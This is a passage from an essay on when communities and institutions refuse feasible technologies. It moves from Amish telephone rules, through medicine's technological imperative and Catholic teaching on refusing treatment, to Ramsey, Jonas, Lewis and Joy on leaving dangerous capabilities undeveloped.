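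Mobile phones have been harder to manage. According to Kelly, the first Amish builders to ask for them had to leave them in their hired drivers' vans. Phones later gained cameras and internet access and became easy to hide. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes one settlement's answer, a bulky desk telephone that runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter and connects to the mobile network. A building crew shares it, everyone can hear the conversation, and it cannot send texts. But Ems also met many people who owned mobile phones against their own church's rule. Once most members have a device, leaders find it hard to object, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, and in those districts the Ordnung follows what members have already done.

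### Growth and leaving

The Amish population has grown under these restrictions. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts it at 421,200 in North America in June 2026, up 32 per cent since 2017. The profile reports that families have five or more children on average, and estimates that at least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as young adults.

The retention rate, the share of children who join the community, is better evidence for the Amish way of life than population growth is. If a couple has five children and 85 per cent of them join, the next generation has 4.25 members for every two parents. If only half joined, it would still have 2.5, and the population would keep growing. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports a case study, cited by Nolt, in which retention rose from the upper 70s in the 1930s to 90 per cent in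 2000. This rise came during the decades when cars and television transformed the lives of other Americans.

Some Amish may stay because leaving is hard. Ems notes that Amish children get relatively little formal education and that shunning can be devastating. Those who leave before baptism generally escape shunning because they have broken no promise, but they still enter the job market with about eight years of school.

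### What a profession or a state could borrow

In all these communities, people set limits before they are tempted. A Jewish accountant who gets a work email on Saturday morning does not have to weigh its importance, because she and her community decided long ago how to handle it. Even the Amish telephone rule, which came after the damage, spared later generations from arguing about each new phone. The limits are also easier to live with because the rules treat owning a thing, having access to it and using it separately. An Amish carpenter can ride in a van he may not own, while a Sabbath-keeper can own a lamp and read by it on the Sabbath but not switch it on.

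The comparison with a whole society has serious weaknesses, though, because these groups live among people who accept the technologies they refuse. Amish builders need drivers with licences, and Broyde and Jachter report an argument that drawing extra current on the Sabbath is a lesser problem outside Israel, where non-Jews run the power stations. The Amish also learn from other people's mistakes. "The Amish use us as an experiment," the researcher Jameson Wetmore told the news site Quartz, in an interview that UnHerd quotes. If a whole society refused a technology, it would have no such neighbours to learn from.

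Dissenters can also leave. The fifth of the Lancaster church that left in 1910 could own telephones nearby without doing the Old Order much harm. If the ban had been on a weapon, one family leaving might have defeated its purpose. A state that bans a weapon therefore has to bind people who never agreed to its rules, so it cannot model the ban on a promise made at baptism.

None of these communities keeps its rules to hold back a rival, but Jews did once have to keep the Sabbath in the face of an enemy. According to the First Book of Maccabees, royal troops attacked a group of Jews on the Sabbath during a revolt in the second century BC. The Jews refused to fight, and about a thousand died. The rebel leader Mattathias and his companions then decided to defend themselves if attacked on the Sabbath, since an enemy could exploit their refusal to fight, but they otherwise kept the day.

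A profession could borrow the most from these communities, because its members join as adults, understand one another's work and can expel a colleague, much as a church district can expel a member. It could let a member try a new technique on condition that the member stop if colleagues found it harmful. It could also review its rules on fixed dates and require anyone who wants a change to justify it. Kelly doubts that outsiders would find this easy, since they are good at trying things but bad at giving them up as a group.

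A state could write its limits and exceptions into law before an emergency, and could arrange access to a technology without ownership of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar with a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Countries can buy from the store if their supply fails, so they have less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make material for bombs.

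The Amish trial is harder to copy because it works only when people can see the device and undo its effects. The Lancaster families could disconnect their telephones, and everyone could see whether the wire was gone. Nobody could recall an engineered virus after a bad trial, and the Amish could not safely watch their neighbours try it first.

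## Medicine: when a feasible treatment may be refused

Doctors try out new treatments much as the Amish try out telephones, but doctors find it harder to give one up. Economists and anthropologists have studied why since the 1960s, and their work includes some of the most detailed evidence of how the technological imperative operates. By the 1960s, Catholic theologians had spent four centuries working out when a patient may refuse treatment.

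### The best care that is technically possible

In *The Growing Demand for Medical Care*, the American economist Victor Fuchs (1968) tried to explain why his country's spending on medical care had grown by 8.4 per cent a year over the previous decade. He attributed 3.6 percentage points of this to higher prices, 1.5 to population growth and 2.5 to higher incomes, then subtracted 0.2 because higher prices led some people to use less care. That left 1.0 point a year unexplained.

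Fuchs looked for the explanation in doctors, who supply care and also advise patients on how much to buy. He thought they followed a "technologic imperative". Training and tradition led them to try to give the best care technically possible, and the only limit they openly recognised was "the state of the art". By contrast, car makers do not build the best car that engineers can design, because doing so would put them out of business. Fuchs noted that even dentists commonly set out several treatments with their prices and let the patient choose.

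One unexplained point of growth is weak evidence for a habit of mind. Fuchs did not measure doctors' motives, and he mentioned other pressures on them, including the fear of malpractice suits. His most useful observation was that doctors often prefer the newer procedure because they know so little about it. They think it is better but cannot say how much better, so they cannot judge whether it is worth the extra cost.

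Insurance removed another reason to hesitate. The sociologist David Mechanic argued in *The Growth of Medical Technology and Bureaucracy* (1977) that insurers and governments had taken over the bills without controlling what doctors did. Costs then rose so steadily that people came to think the rise was almost inevitable.

### How a treatment becomes an obligation

For *The Technological Imperative in Medical Practice* (Koenig, 1988), Barbara Koenig, an anthropologist and former intensive care nurse, studied the imperative at work in plasma exchange. In this treatment, a machine draws a patient's blood, discards the liquid part and returns the cells with a substitute fluid. Doctors used it for diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. Nobody kept an official count, but one market research firm estimated that American hospitals performed 5,000 exchanges in 1977 and 40,000 in 1980,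 before anyone had established how well the treatment worked.

Koenig visited twelve treatment units in the United States and Britain, watched more than 200 exchanges and interviewed 25 doctors, as well as patients, nurses and manufacturers. In a unit's early days, doctors stayed at the bedside and improvised. Later the nurses took over and followed a fixed procedure. Patients and staff bet on when a session would finish, and a patient might announce that this was his 105th exchange. Junior doctors who arrived after the nurses took over had never known the treatment as an experiment.

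Once the treatment felt routine, doctors felt obliged to provide it, and they gave it to patients outside any controlled trial, sometimes despite contrary evidence. One doctor told Koenig that withholding it for the sake of a trial seemed like a "Buchenwald approach to medicine". Koenig concluded that trials themselves help make a treatment routine, because a hospital has to buy the machine and train people to run it before testing whether the machine is useful.

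Fees cannot be the whole explanation, because British doctors earned nothing extra by using the machine and Koenig saw the same process in both countries. She also recalled that, when she was a nurse, a three-year-old nearly died on a dialysis machine suited to adults. The staff could have done the dialysis more safely by hand, but the doctors kept using the machine. Her account comes close to showing that people sometimes use a technology just because they can, but it is one nurse's memory, and the doctors may have cared about prestige.

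Koenig interviewed almost nobody who had decided against plasma exchange, so her study cannot show how many doctors resisted using it or what helped them resist. The treatment also proved valuable for some patients. A 1991 Canadian trial supported its use in thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare blood disease that once killed about nine in ten patients, but a controlled trial in rheumatoid arthritis found no benefit. The doctors' sense of obligation was therefore a poor guide to which patients would benefit.

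The Norwegian philosopher Bjørn Hofmann asked in a 2002 article whether health care has a technological imperative. He examined other writers' arguments, without doing fieldwork, and rejected the view that technology leaves doctors no choice. *Too much technology* (2015) describes tests that uncover new conditions, which then lead to more tests and treatment. But Hofmann objected that people who blame an autonomous technology for this "reduce our responsibility". Koenig's evidence is compatible with his view, since everything she described was done by people who could have acted differently.

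Doctors often recognise when treatment is excessive. In a study published in 2013, Thanh Huynh and colleagues asked specialists in five Los Angeles intensive care units every day for three months whether any patient was receiving futile treatment. The specialists judged treatment futile for 123 of 1,136 patients, about 11 per cent, and probably futile for another 98. Most of the 123 died within six months. The patients or their families might not have shared the doctors' opinions. The doctors' most common reason was that the burdens of treatment grossly outweighed the benefits, which is very close to the rule theologians have taught since the sixteenth century.

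### Ordinary and extraordinary means

The rule on refusing treatment began with a question about food. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who taught at Salamanca in the 1530s, asked whether a sick person who could hardly bear to eat sinned by not eating. He thought not, if the effort of eating was a kind of torment. He also thought no one had to buy the most nourishing food. A patient whose doctor prescribed chicken and partridge could eat eggs instead, even if the better diet would lengthen his life. Later in the century, theologians said a patient could also refuse amputation, which surgeons then performed without anaesthetic. By the 1590s they called the means of preserving life that a person must use "ordinary" and the rest "extraordinary".

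Juan de Lugo, a Spanish cardinal of the next century, dealt with treatments that are easy but do little good. He imagined a man condemned to burn who has enough water to put out only part of the fire. The man need not use it, because it would only delay his death a little.

Pope Pius XII applied the rule to respirators in an address on 24 November 1957, which the Vatican publishes in Spanish as *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica*. He was answering Bruno Haid, who ran the anaesthesia department at a surgical clinic in Innsbruck and had asked whether doctors must keep deeply unconscious patients on respirators when there was no hope of recovery. The pope said that people must take care of their lives, but normally they need use only ordinary means, which impose no extraordinary burden on themselves or anyone else. What counts as ordinary depends on the person,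 place, period and culture. A stricter duty, he said, would be too heavy for most people and would get in the way of more important goods.

Pius XII concluded that doctors were free to use the respirator in such cases but seldom obliged to. They had no rights over a patient except those the patient gave them. If attempting resuscitation was more than a family could in conscience be asked to bear, the family could insist that the doctor stop, and the doctor could agree, even though the patient's heart would stop within minutes. The pope denied that this was euthanasia. He left it to doctors to determine when someone had died.

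His answer plainly denies that whatever can be done must be done, in a case where the feasible act would prolong a life. But "ordinary" was a risky word, because most doctors take it to mean customary. According to Koenig, a treatment can become customary within a few years, whether or not it has become easier to bear.

In its *Declaration on Euthanasia*, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (1980) warned of a "technological attitude that threatens to become an abuse", and noted that some people now preferred to speak of "proportionate" and "disproportionate" means. It said that nobody can be obliged to accept a technique that is "already in use" but carries a risk or is burdensome. The test is to compare the complexity, risk and cost of the treatment with the result expected for the particular patient, given his or her condition and physical and moral resources.

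The Congregation allowed patients to try experimental treatments, and to stop them if the results were disappointing. It said that refusing a disproportionate treatment is not equivalent to suicide. The patient may be accepting the human condition, or may want to spare the family or community excessive expense. Ordinary care must continue in any case.

By 2020 several countries had legalised euthanasia, and priests wanted to know how to minister to people who had asked for it. The Vatican (2020) answered in *Samaritanus Bonus*, a letter on the care of critically ill and dying people. It kept the test for refusing treatment and told doctors they have a duty to avoid aggressive treatment that only prolongs dying. It also insisted that incurable patients are still owed care.

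### Karen Ann Quinlan

In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, a 21-year-old from New Jersey, stopped breathing after taking alcohol and tranquillisers. Doctors put her on a respirator and fed her through a tube, but she never regained consciousness. Her parents were Catholics, and their parish priest told them about Pius XII's address. That summer her parents asked the doctors to remove the respirator. The doctors refused because they believed removing it would go against accepted medical practice.

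The 1980 test, applied to the respirator, works as follows:

1. What could the treatment achieve? It could keep her alive, and her doctors expected her to die without it. None of them thought it could restore her consciousness.
2. What did it involve? She needed intensive care around the clock and a tube in her windpipe, with a constant risk of infection. As far as anyone could tell, she felt nothing, so most of the burden that people were aware of fell on her family.
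3. Was the result in proportion, for her? A respirator that carries a patient through pneumonia may be well worth the same discomfort. For her it offered only more time in the same condition, and her parents judged that this was not enough.
4. Who could decide? She could not, so her parents had to judge what she would have wanted. Friends remembered her saying that she would not want machines to keep her alive.
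5. What were her parents trying to do? They wanted to end a treatment, and would not have agreed to an injection to kill her.

The test therefore permitted the parents to have the respirator removed, but they would also have done nothing wrong by waiting longer.

A trial judge sided with the doctors. In March 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court overruled him and allowed Karen Ann Quinlan's father, as her guardian, to have the respirator removed if her doctors and a hospital committee agreed that she had no reasonable prospect of regaining awareness. The court quoted the local bishop, Lawrence Casey, who had used Pius XII's teaching to defend her parents, but it based its decision on her constitutional right to privacy.

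The doctors had been wrong about what would happen. After they weaned her off the respirator in May, she breathed on her own and lived another nine years. Her parents never asked anyone to remove the feeding tube. Their conduct shows that a person can refuse a treatment without aiming at death, but the case also shows that the test depends on predictions that may be wrong.

### Food through a tube

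The Quinlans regarded the feeding tube as ordinary care, but many Catholic theologians came to disagree. A patient who cannot swallow depends on the tube just as a patient who cannot breathe depends on a respirator, and a surgeon often has to insert it. An earlier Vatican guide, which the Protection of Conscience Project excerpts, had called artificial feeding part of the normal treatment due to a patient "when this is not burdensome for him". The guide left open what would count as a burden to a permanently unconscious patient.

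In March 2004 John Paul II told a conference in Rome that giving food and water, even artificially, is a natural way of preserving life and not a medical act. He called it obligatory in principle for patients in a vegetative state, so long as it nourishes them and relieves suffering. The Congregation confirmed this three years later, with exceptions for patients who could not absorb the food, patients whose feeding tube caused serious discomfort, and very poor or remote places.

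Defenders of the pope's position can point out that removing a feeding tube is unlike removing a respirator. A patient taken off a respirator might go on breathing, as Karen Quinlan did, but nobody survives without food and water. In 1986 a Massachusetts court let Paul Brophy's family move him to a hospital willing to withdraw his feeding tube, and he died eight days after the transfer. The critics have historical support, since Vitoria worked out the rule by asking when a sick person could stop eating. If the effort to eat can be too much for a conscious patient, it is hard to see why feeding by machine should be exempt from the comparison.

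The disagreement continues. In 2024 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Vatican, noted that artificial feeding relies on laboratory preparations and technical devices, and said that doctors must respect a patient's informed refusal of it.

### Burdensome treatment or burdensome life?

If Karen Quinlan felt nothing, the respirator was not hurting her. Her parents may have judged that her life in that state was not worth prolonging, and described this as a judgement about a machine. Disabled people have good reason to fear such judgements. In Indiana in 1982, the parents of a baby with Down syndrome refused an operation, routine for other children, that would have let him swallow food. He died within a week. His parents most likely refused more because he had Down syndrome than because of the surgery itself.

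This case suggests asking whether people would accept the treatment for a patient who was otherwise the same but not disabled. If they would, the treatment is not what they find burdensome. The baby's parents fail this test. It helps less with the Quinlans, because the respirator offered their daughter so little because of her condition, and no one can compare her with a patient who had the same injury but was awake.

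The safest course is to let patients weigh the burdens for themselves. Gerhart and colleagues found in 1994 that only 18 per cent of emergency staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal injury, while 92 per cent of people with such injuries said they were. The doctrine already gives the patient the main say, but it is weakest when the patient has left no instructions and somebody healthy has to imagine how the patient would judge the burdens.

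### Is it just cost-benefit analysis?

The 1980 test includes cost, and the Congregation even let doctors judge that "the investment in instruments and personnel" is out of proportion to the likely result. Fuchs similarly wanted doctors to weigh extra benefits against extra costs.

Suppose that a drug costs £60,000 and gives one patient in ten an extra year of life, so that each year gained costs £600,000. A health service using cost-benefit analysis would probably spend the money on something else. The Catholic test concerns what the drug offers this patient, and it never permits killing her to save money. She may refuse the drug, even if the service would pay, because she does not want to spend her last months in hospital. She may also take it if she can get it without neglecting other duties, since Pius XII allowed people to do more than they must.

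The two methods do converge when someone else is paying. A patient who refuses treatment to spare the community expense may be acting generously, or she may have come to see herself as a financial burden. The Congregation required doctors to consider the reasonable wishes of the patient and family. It did not explain how to tell a free decision from one made under pressure, and a hospital short of beds has an incentive not to check.

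Despite these disputes, the doctrine gives a clear example of someone declining a real good without despising it. A woman who refuses a third round of chemotherapy can be grateful for the first two and hope that her daughter's doctors will have something better. Nobody is entitled to ask her to prove that chemotherapy is bad.

Her reasons do not settle whether a laboratory should develop the next drug, because the test compares a treatment with one patient's condition and so applies only once the treatment exists and someone needs it. Theologians who wanted to stop some medical research before it produced anything, such as the American Methodist Paul Ramsey, had to find other arguments. People who decide never to build respirators are deciding for everyone who would have wanted one, while a patient who refuses a respirator leaves it available to others.

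## Arguments for leaving some capabilities undeveloped

Anyone who wants a drug or a weapon left undeveloped owes reasons to the people it would have helped. Paul Ramsey gave such reasons in 1970. The literary scholar C. S. Lewis in 1943, Hans Jonas in the 1970s and the software engineer Bill Joy in 2000 gave theirs on quite different grounds.

### Knowledge at somebody else's expense

In 1966 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg defended cloning and genetic engineering as means of improvement. The Protestant theologians Joseph Fletcher and Ramsey then debated cloning in what *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry* calls the first influential exchange on the subject by academic ethicists. Fletcher supported cloning if it served the greatest good of the greatest number, while Ramsey argued against it in *Fabricated Man* (1970).

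One of his reasons was religious. McCormick (1972), in *Genetic Medicine*, a survey by a Jesuit who shared most of Ramsey's conclusions, traces it to the opening of John's Gospel and the letter to the Ephesians. Ramsey took these texts to mean that God had joined procreation to married love and that people may not separate them. His other reason does not depend on scripture:

1. Nobody may expose a person to serious risk for other people's benefit without that person's consent.
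2. A child who does not exist yet cannot consent, and has no illness that the risk might cure.
3. The first attempts to clone a child would expose that child to serious risk.
4. Nobody can find out whether cloning children is safe except by making such attempts.
5. So nobody can rightly find out.

Ramsey thought the argument about cloning had to come before any attempt at it, whereas Oppenheimer's physicists argued about the atomic bomb after they had made it work. His reason was that "there is no way by which we can morally get to know" whether cloning is feasible. He also wrote that the good things people do are complete only because of the things they refuse to do. On this view, a profession does well both by curing children and by refusing to experiment on them, and it has not failed if it never learns how to clone them.

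Ramsey thought risk was sometimes acceptable. A surgeon could try a drastic genetic treatment on a child who was already ill, if it added no danger beyond what she already faced. But he thought couples who might pass on Huntington's disease should not rely on genetic surgery to have a child until it had no discernible risk. Before then, they should avoid conceiving, if necessary by "using three contraceptives at once".

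Even if every step is sound, the argument limits how people may learn to do something, not whether they may do it. McCormick found a morally acceptable way to develop the artificial placenta, a capability that Ramsey had ruled out. If a pregnant woman is dying and her child is too young to survive outside the womb, the device is the child's only chance. Doctors who try it are therefore treating a patient, and they learn how it works as they do so. Animal studies offer another route. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry* mentions a 2020 study in which researchers produced healthy cloned macaque monkeys.

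Ramsey's defenders can reply that neither route fully justifies cloning a child. Cloning does not rescue a child who is already in danger, and the first attempt would still be untested in humans, however many healthy monkeys had been cloned. This is a good reply while the risk is high. But ordinary conception is risky too, since about 3 per cent of babies have a serious birth defect. If the evidence showed that the risk of cloning was near that level, the first premise could not rule out cloning without also ruling out having children in the ordinary way.

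The theologian Paul Ramsey and the physician Leon Kass opposed in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s because they considered it an experiment on the child. That objection has little force against clinics that offer it today, because the treatment now has a long record, but the first doctors to try it could not have known how it would turn out.

Someone may also gain the knowledge unethically, and others can then use it. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison, but other scientists still know that such embryos can become living children. Ramsey's argument implies that the experiment was wrong, but not that other scientists should ignore its result.

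The English philosopher Derek Parfit raised a deeper difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A cloned child would not have existed without the cloning. If she has a defect but is glad to be alive, the clinic has not made her worse off, so it is hard to say how it harmed her. Ramsey's best answer is that people can wrong someone without making her worse off, as they would if they conceived a child in order to sell her.

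McCormick also asked Ramsey why parents who may consent to a child's treatment may not consent to an experiment. Ramsey's principle had no exception for small risks, and would have forbidden even a cheek swab taken purely for research. McCormick thought parents could reasonably presume a child's agreement to something that barely burdened the child. He still suspected that a complete ban might be wise in practice, because ambitious researchers tended to call procedures trivial when their patients would not.

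Ramsey's opponents often relied on the technological imperative. Fletcher wrote that people would "have to change" their ideas of what a father, a mother or a family is. McCormick answered that they would have to do so only if medicine ought to do whatever it can, and called this a surrender to the "scientific imperative". Another critic, Charles Stinson, had no doubt that society would be cloning especially valuable individuals within a century, though this has not happened after more than half a century. He thought that the first clone would make Ramsey's rules irrelevant. McCormick replied that it was still relevant to ask whether anyone should have built the first atomic bomb. He called the belief that "because we can we certainly will do" the "real and ultimate pessimism".

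### Stakes that nobody could win back

Jonas worried about the whole species rather than, like Ramsey, the individual child. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) argued that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concerned people who lived at the same time and fairly close together. Nature then seemed able to look after itself, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects. The effects of modern technology are vast, cumulative and often irreversible, and people's power to act has outgrown their ability to foresee the results. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

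Jonas thought that even Kant's test, which asks whether one could will that everybody follow the same rule, could not protect the future, because the idea of humanity ending involves no logical contradiction. He therefore proposed a new imperative, addressed mainly to governments, and worded it in four ways. The first is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". "Genuine" means more than survival, since Jonas also worried about drugs that would make schoolchildren docile and about the abolition of death, which would require people to stop having children.

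Jonas turned this into a method in his later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In a section headed "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis", he argued that when the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to forecasts of disaster than to forecasts of success. He reasoned that a species has little room for mistakes on such a scale, and that technical developments gather momentum that makes them hard to correct. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), a Spanish survey of ideas about the long-term future, describes his "heuristics of fear" as disproportionate attention to the worst possible scenarios. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's prohibition against ever making "the existence or essence of man as a whole" a stake in a gamble.

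In steps, the argument is:

1. People have a duty to ensure that genuine human life continues.
2. Nobody may stake the whole of humanity on an improvement, however good the odds, because the stake includes everyone else's existence.
3. Some technologies could end human life or permanently disfigure it, and nobody can foresee their effects well enough to exclude this.
4. When credible forecasts about such a technology conflict, people should act on the bad one.
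5. So people should leave such a technology undeveloped if all it offers is improvement.

Suppose that a project has a 98 per cent chance of gaining 100 units of benefit and a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000, where the loss stands for the end of humanity. Its expected value, the average result weighted by probability, is:

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 98 − 20 = +78

A gambler who could repeat this bet would profit from it. Jonas forbids it because nobody could play again after losing. Many people will think 1,000 is far too small a figure for the end of humanity. At 4,900 the expected value falls to zero, and above that it is negative, which is also a reason to refuse the bet. Jonas's rule therefore changes the decision only when the expected value is positive.

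The first atomic test may have been such a case. Joy (2000) reports in *Why the future doesn't need us* that Edward Teller had calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation reduced the danger to three chances in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounted to roughly 6,900 expected deaths, not counting future generations. A planner who expected the bomb to save more lives than that by ending the war would have gone ahead. Jonas's rule would have stopped the test, as long as the danger remained credible. Teller later said that he had been able to rule out the danger entirely, so a rule that follows the bad forecast must leave people time to check that forecast.

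Now suppose that leaving the project undone carries a 3 per cent chance of the same catastrophe, perhaps because the project would have protected people from a plague. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −30. The ban on staking humanity seems to forbid both courses, since either might end in catastrophe, yet people must take one of them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has likewise argued that strict versions of the precautionary principle lead to paralysis.

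Jonas could not easily argue that only the project is a gamble, on the grounds that nobody chose the plague. His first premise makes the survival of humanity a duty, and people who let a plague wipe out humanity would have failed in that duty.

Jonas had a better answer in the book. He allowed that a statesman might stake a nation's existence to save it from destruction, though never to make it greater. If the same exception applies to humanity, people may compare the two dangers, and should choose the project because a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe is lower than a 3 per cent chance. Under this rule, they must make the chance of catastrophe as small as possible and consider other benefits only afterwards. The rule no longer paralyses anyone, but it is still severe. If the project carried a 3.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, people would have to reject it whatever else it offered, because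 of a difference of a tenth of a percentage point that nobody could measure.

People can also often delay a project rather than abandon it. If doing nothing carries a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year for thirty years, a five-year delay adds about 0.5 per cent. If researchers use that time to halve the project's own risk to 1 per cent, the total is about 1.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for starting at once and about 3 per cent for never starting. Jonas's argument is probably most convincing as a case for this kind of delay, which helps only if somebody does the safety work in the meantime.

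### Power over other people

Jonas complained that democratic governments answer only to people who are already alive: "The non-existent has no lobby." Thirty years earlier, Lewis (1943), in *The Abolition of Man*, had described later generations as subject to the power of people living now. He pointed out that some people can withhold the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive from others, and that people are targets of bombs and propaganda as well as passengers and listeners. He concluded that what people call humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

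Lewis expected the process to end with planners, whom he called the Conditioners, who would use selective breeding and psychology to decide what human beings would be like. His argument can be put in these steps:

1. Each new power over nature belongs to some people, who can withhold it from others or use it on them.
2. A power to shape human character lets one generation control all later ones.
3. Such control is arbitrary unless the people who have it obey a moral law that they did not make.
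4. People who can manufacture conscience no longer obey such a law, because they decide what conscience will contain.
5. So people should not acquire the power to redesign human nature.

Lewis denied that he was attacking science. He hoped for a new kind that would not explain human beings away, though he thought "something like repentance" might be necessary first. He used the Chinese word Tao for the traditional moral law. Older teachers had obeyed it and passed it on, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The Conditioners could not rely on a sense of duty to decide whether others should have one, so Lewis thought they would end up following their impulses.

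Lewis argued that public ownership and public control of research would not prevent some people from holding power over others. Without a world state, he reasoned, public control would still give one nation power over others. Within a nation, it would give majorities power over minorities and, in practice, the government power over everyone.

This is true, but it proves less than Lewis wanted. A majority that may lose the next election and must obey the courts is much less dangerous than a few hundred planners whom nobody can remove. By his reasoning, state schools and traffic laws would also be suspect. Wide access and democratic control are therefore fairly good answers for the aeroplane and the wireless.

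People who have yet to be born cannot vote on the technologies they will inherit, though they can later reverse many of their ancestors' choices. A new government can replace a school curriculum in a few years, but if parents altered the genes of most children in a country, their descendants might live with the results for centuries. This argument for restraint is strongest when a change would be that hard to reverse. It does not always justify refusing a technology, since people who had declined to eradicate smallpox would also have been deciding for their descendants, and some theologians think such refusals are wrong.

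The fourth premise is the weakest. A mother able to remove her child's sense of guilt could still believe that doing so would be wrong. She would lose her moral guidance, as the Conditioners do, only if she had already stopped believing in moral truth, as Lewis assumed they had. His argument is about the combination of a technology for shaping character and a ruling class of moral sceptics. A person with firm moral beliefs might use the technology well, but could not be sure that her successors would share those beliefs.

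### Technologies that copy themselves

Giving more people a capability makes it harder for a few to dominate the rest, but it can make accidents and attacks more likely. Suppose each laboratory able to make a lethal virus has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is about 1 per cent with 10 such laboratories and about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) with 1,000.

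Joy had this sort of danger in mind. He was a founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and had written software that much of the early internet used. In April 2000 he published a long essay in *Wired* magazine about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules, and some of its advocates hoped for "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Joy argued as follows:

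1. These fields may produce organisms or machines that copy themselves, so a single release could spread without limit.
2. People will be able to use them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants, so small groups could cause mass destruction.
3. Defences will not be ready in time, or will be as dangerous as the things they are meant to stop.
4. Once the knowledge is out, nobody can take it back.
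5. So people should give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous, and limit their pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

Joy called this last step "relinquishment". He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but with the new machines "one bot can become many". His example of a bad defence was a proposal by Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, for a sort of immune system of tiny machines to protect all living things. Joy feared that it might attack them instead.

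Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, thought the dangers were real. But in *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that people cannot give up a whole field such as nanotechnology. It results from a drive to make things smaller that runs through all of engineering, and thousands of separate projects contribute to it, so a government could not end it by cancelling one project. He argued that a broad ban would deprive people with cancer of treatments and push the work underground, leaving terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

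Kurzweil recommended "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. He endorsed a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying machines would have to fetch their instructions from a secure central computer, so that a machine that escaped could not multiply.

Other critics were less accommodating. The philosopher Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that would become a "frightening dystopia" if governments enforced it. In a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that people cannot agree even in hindsight on whether cars have been good for society. He doubted they could decide in advance which technologies to forgo.

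Joy had a precedent in the United States' decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. By his account, officials saw that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy, so the country would be safer if it never created them. This reasoning is strongest for a country that is ahead, because others would copy its discoveries. The example also partly answers Dertouzos, since it is easier to judge a weapon in advance than a car.

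Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police than nuclear ones. Commercial and military work would look alike, and companies would have to open their laboratories to inspectors and give up some privacy and trade-secret protection. He wanted scientists to swear an oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people could manage without broad bans. These viruses also copy themselves, yet he estimated that the damage they did was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. The comparison is not very reassuring, because engineers survive each computer virus attack and can then improve their defences, but they might not survive the first release of a lethal organism. Kurzweil expected people to take a deadly threat much more seriously, which is plausible, but they might still not be ready in time.

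Joy and Kurzweil agreed on more than their exchange suggested. Joy thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, so he did not want to end genetic engineering, and Kurzweil agreed that engineers should never build certain machines. They disagreed about how precisely people could separate the technologies to give up from those to keep. Biologists have since made one such distinction quite precisely. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards creating "mirror" bacteria, argued that nobody should create them. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. The scientists did not object to making individual mirror molecules for use as drugs.

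Joy's forecasts have had mixed success. In 2000 he thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. His second premise has held up better in biology, where making DNA to order has become much cheaper.

### What each argument covers

The four arguments apply at different stages, from research through building and deployment to everyday use.

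| Argument | Stage it covers | Facts it needs | Religious premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey: wrongful means | Research that endangers people who cannot consent | The first trials are dangerous, and no harmless route leads to the same knowledge | None in the argument from consent; his argument about parenthood is Christian |
| Jonas: irreversible stakes | Any stage that puts humanity at stake, most often deployment and use | A credible forecast of total and permanent loss, but no exact probability | None, but it assumes that humanity ought to go on existing |
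| Lewis: power over others | Building and using the means to shape human character | The means work, and later generations cannot undo the results | None, but it assumes an objective moral law |
| Joy: relinquishment | Research and publication, because knowledge is enough to do harm | The technology copies itself, is cheap to use and has no timely defence, and a ban would work | None |

Ramsey's argument applies most strongly to a fertility clinic that wants to clone its patients. Lewis's applies if the clinic means to choose what sort of people there will be. Joy's does not apply, since cloned children do not copy themselves. Jonas's question about who has the right to experiment on future human beings is relevant, but a few clones would hardly put humanity as a whole at stake.

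The result is almost the reverse for a dangerous virus. In 2011 researchers in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Joy's argument fits this work best, because anyone with the published method and a suitable laboratory might repeat the experiment. Ramsey's applies only if everyone an escaped virus might infect counts as an unwilling subject of the experiment. Jonas's depends largely on whether a flu pandemic could end humanity or would only kill a great many people, as the one in 1918 did.

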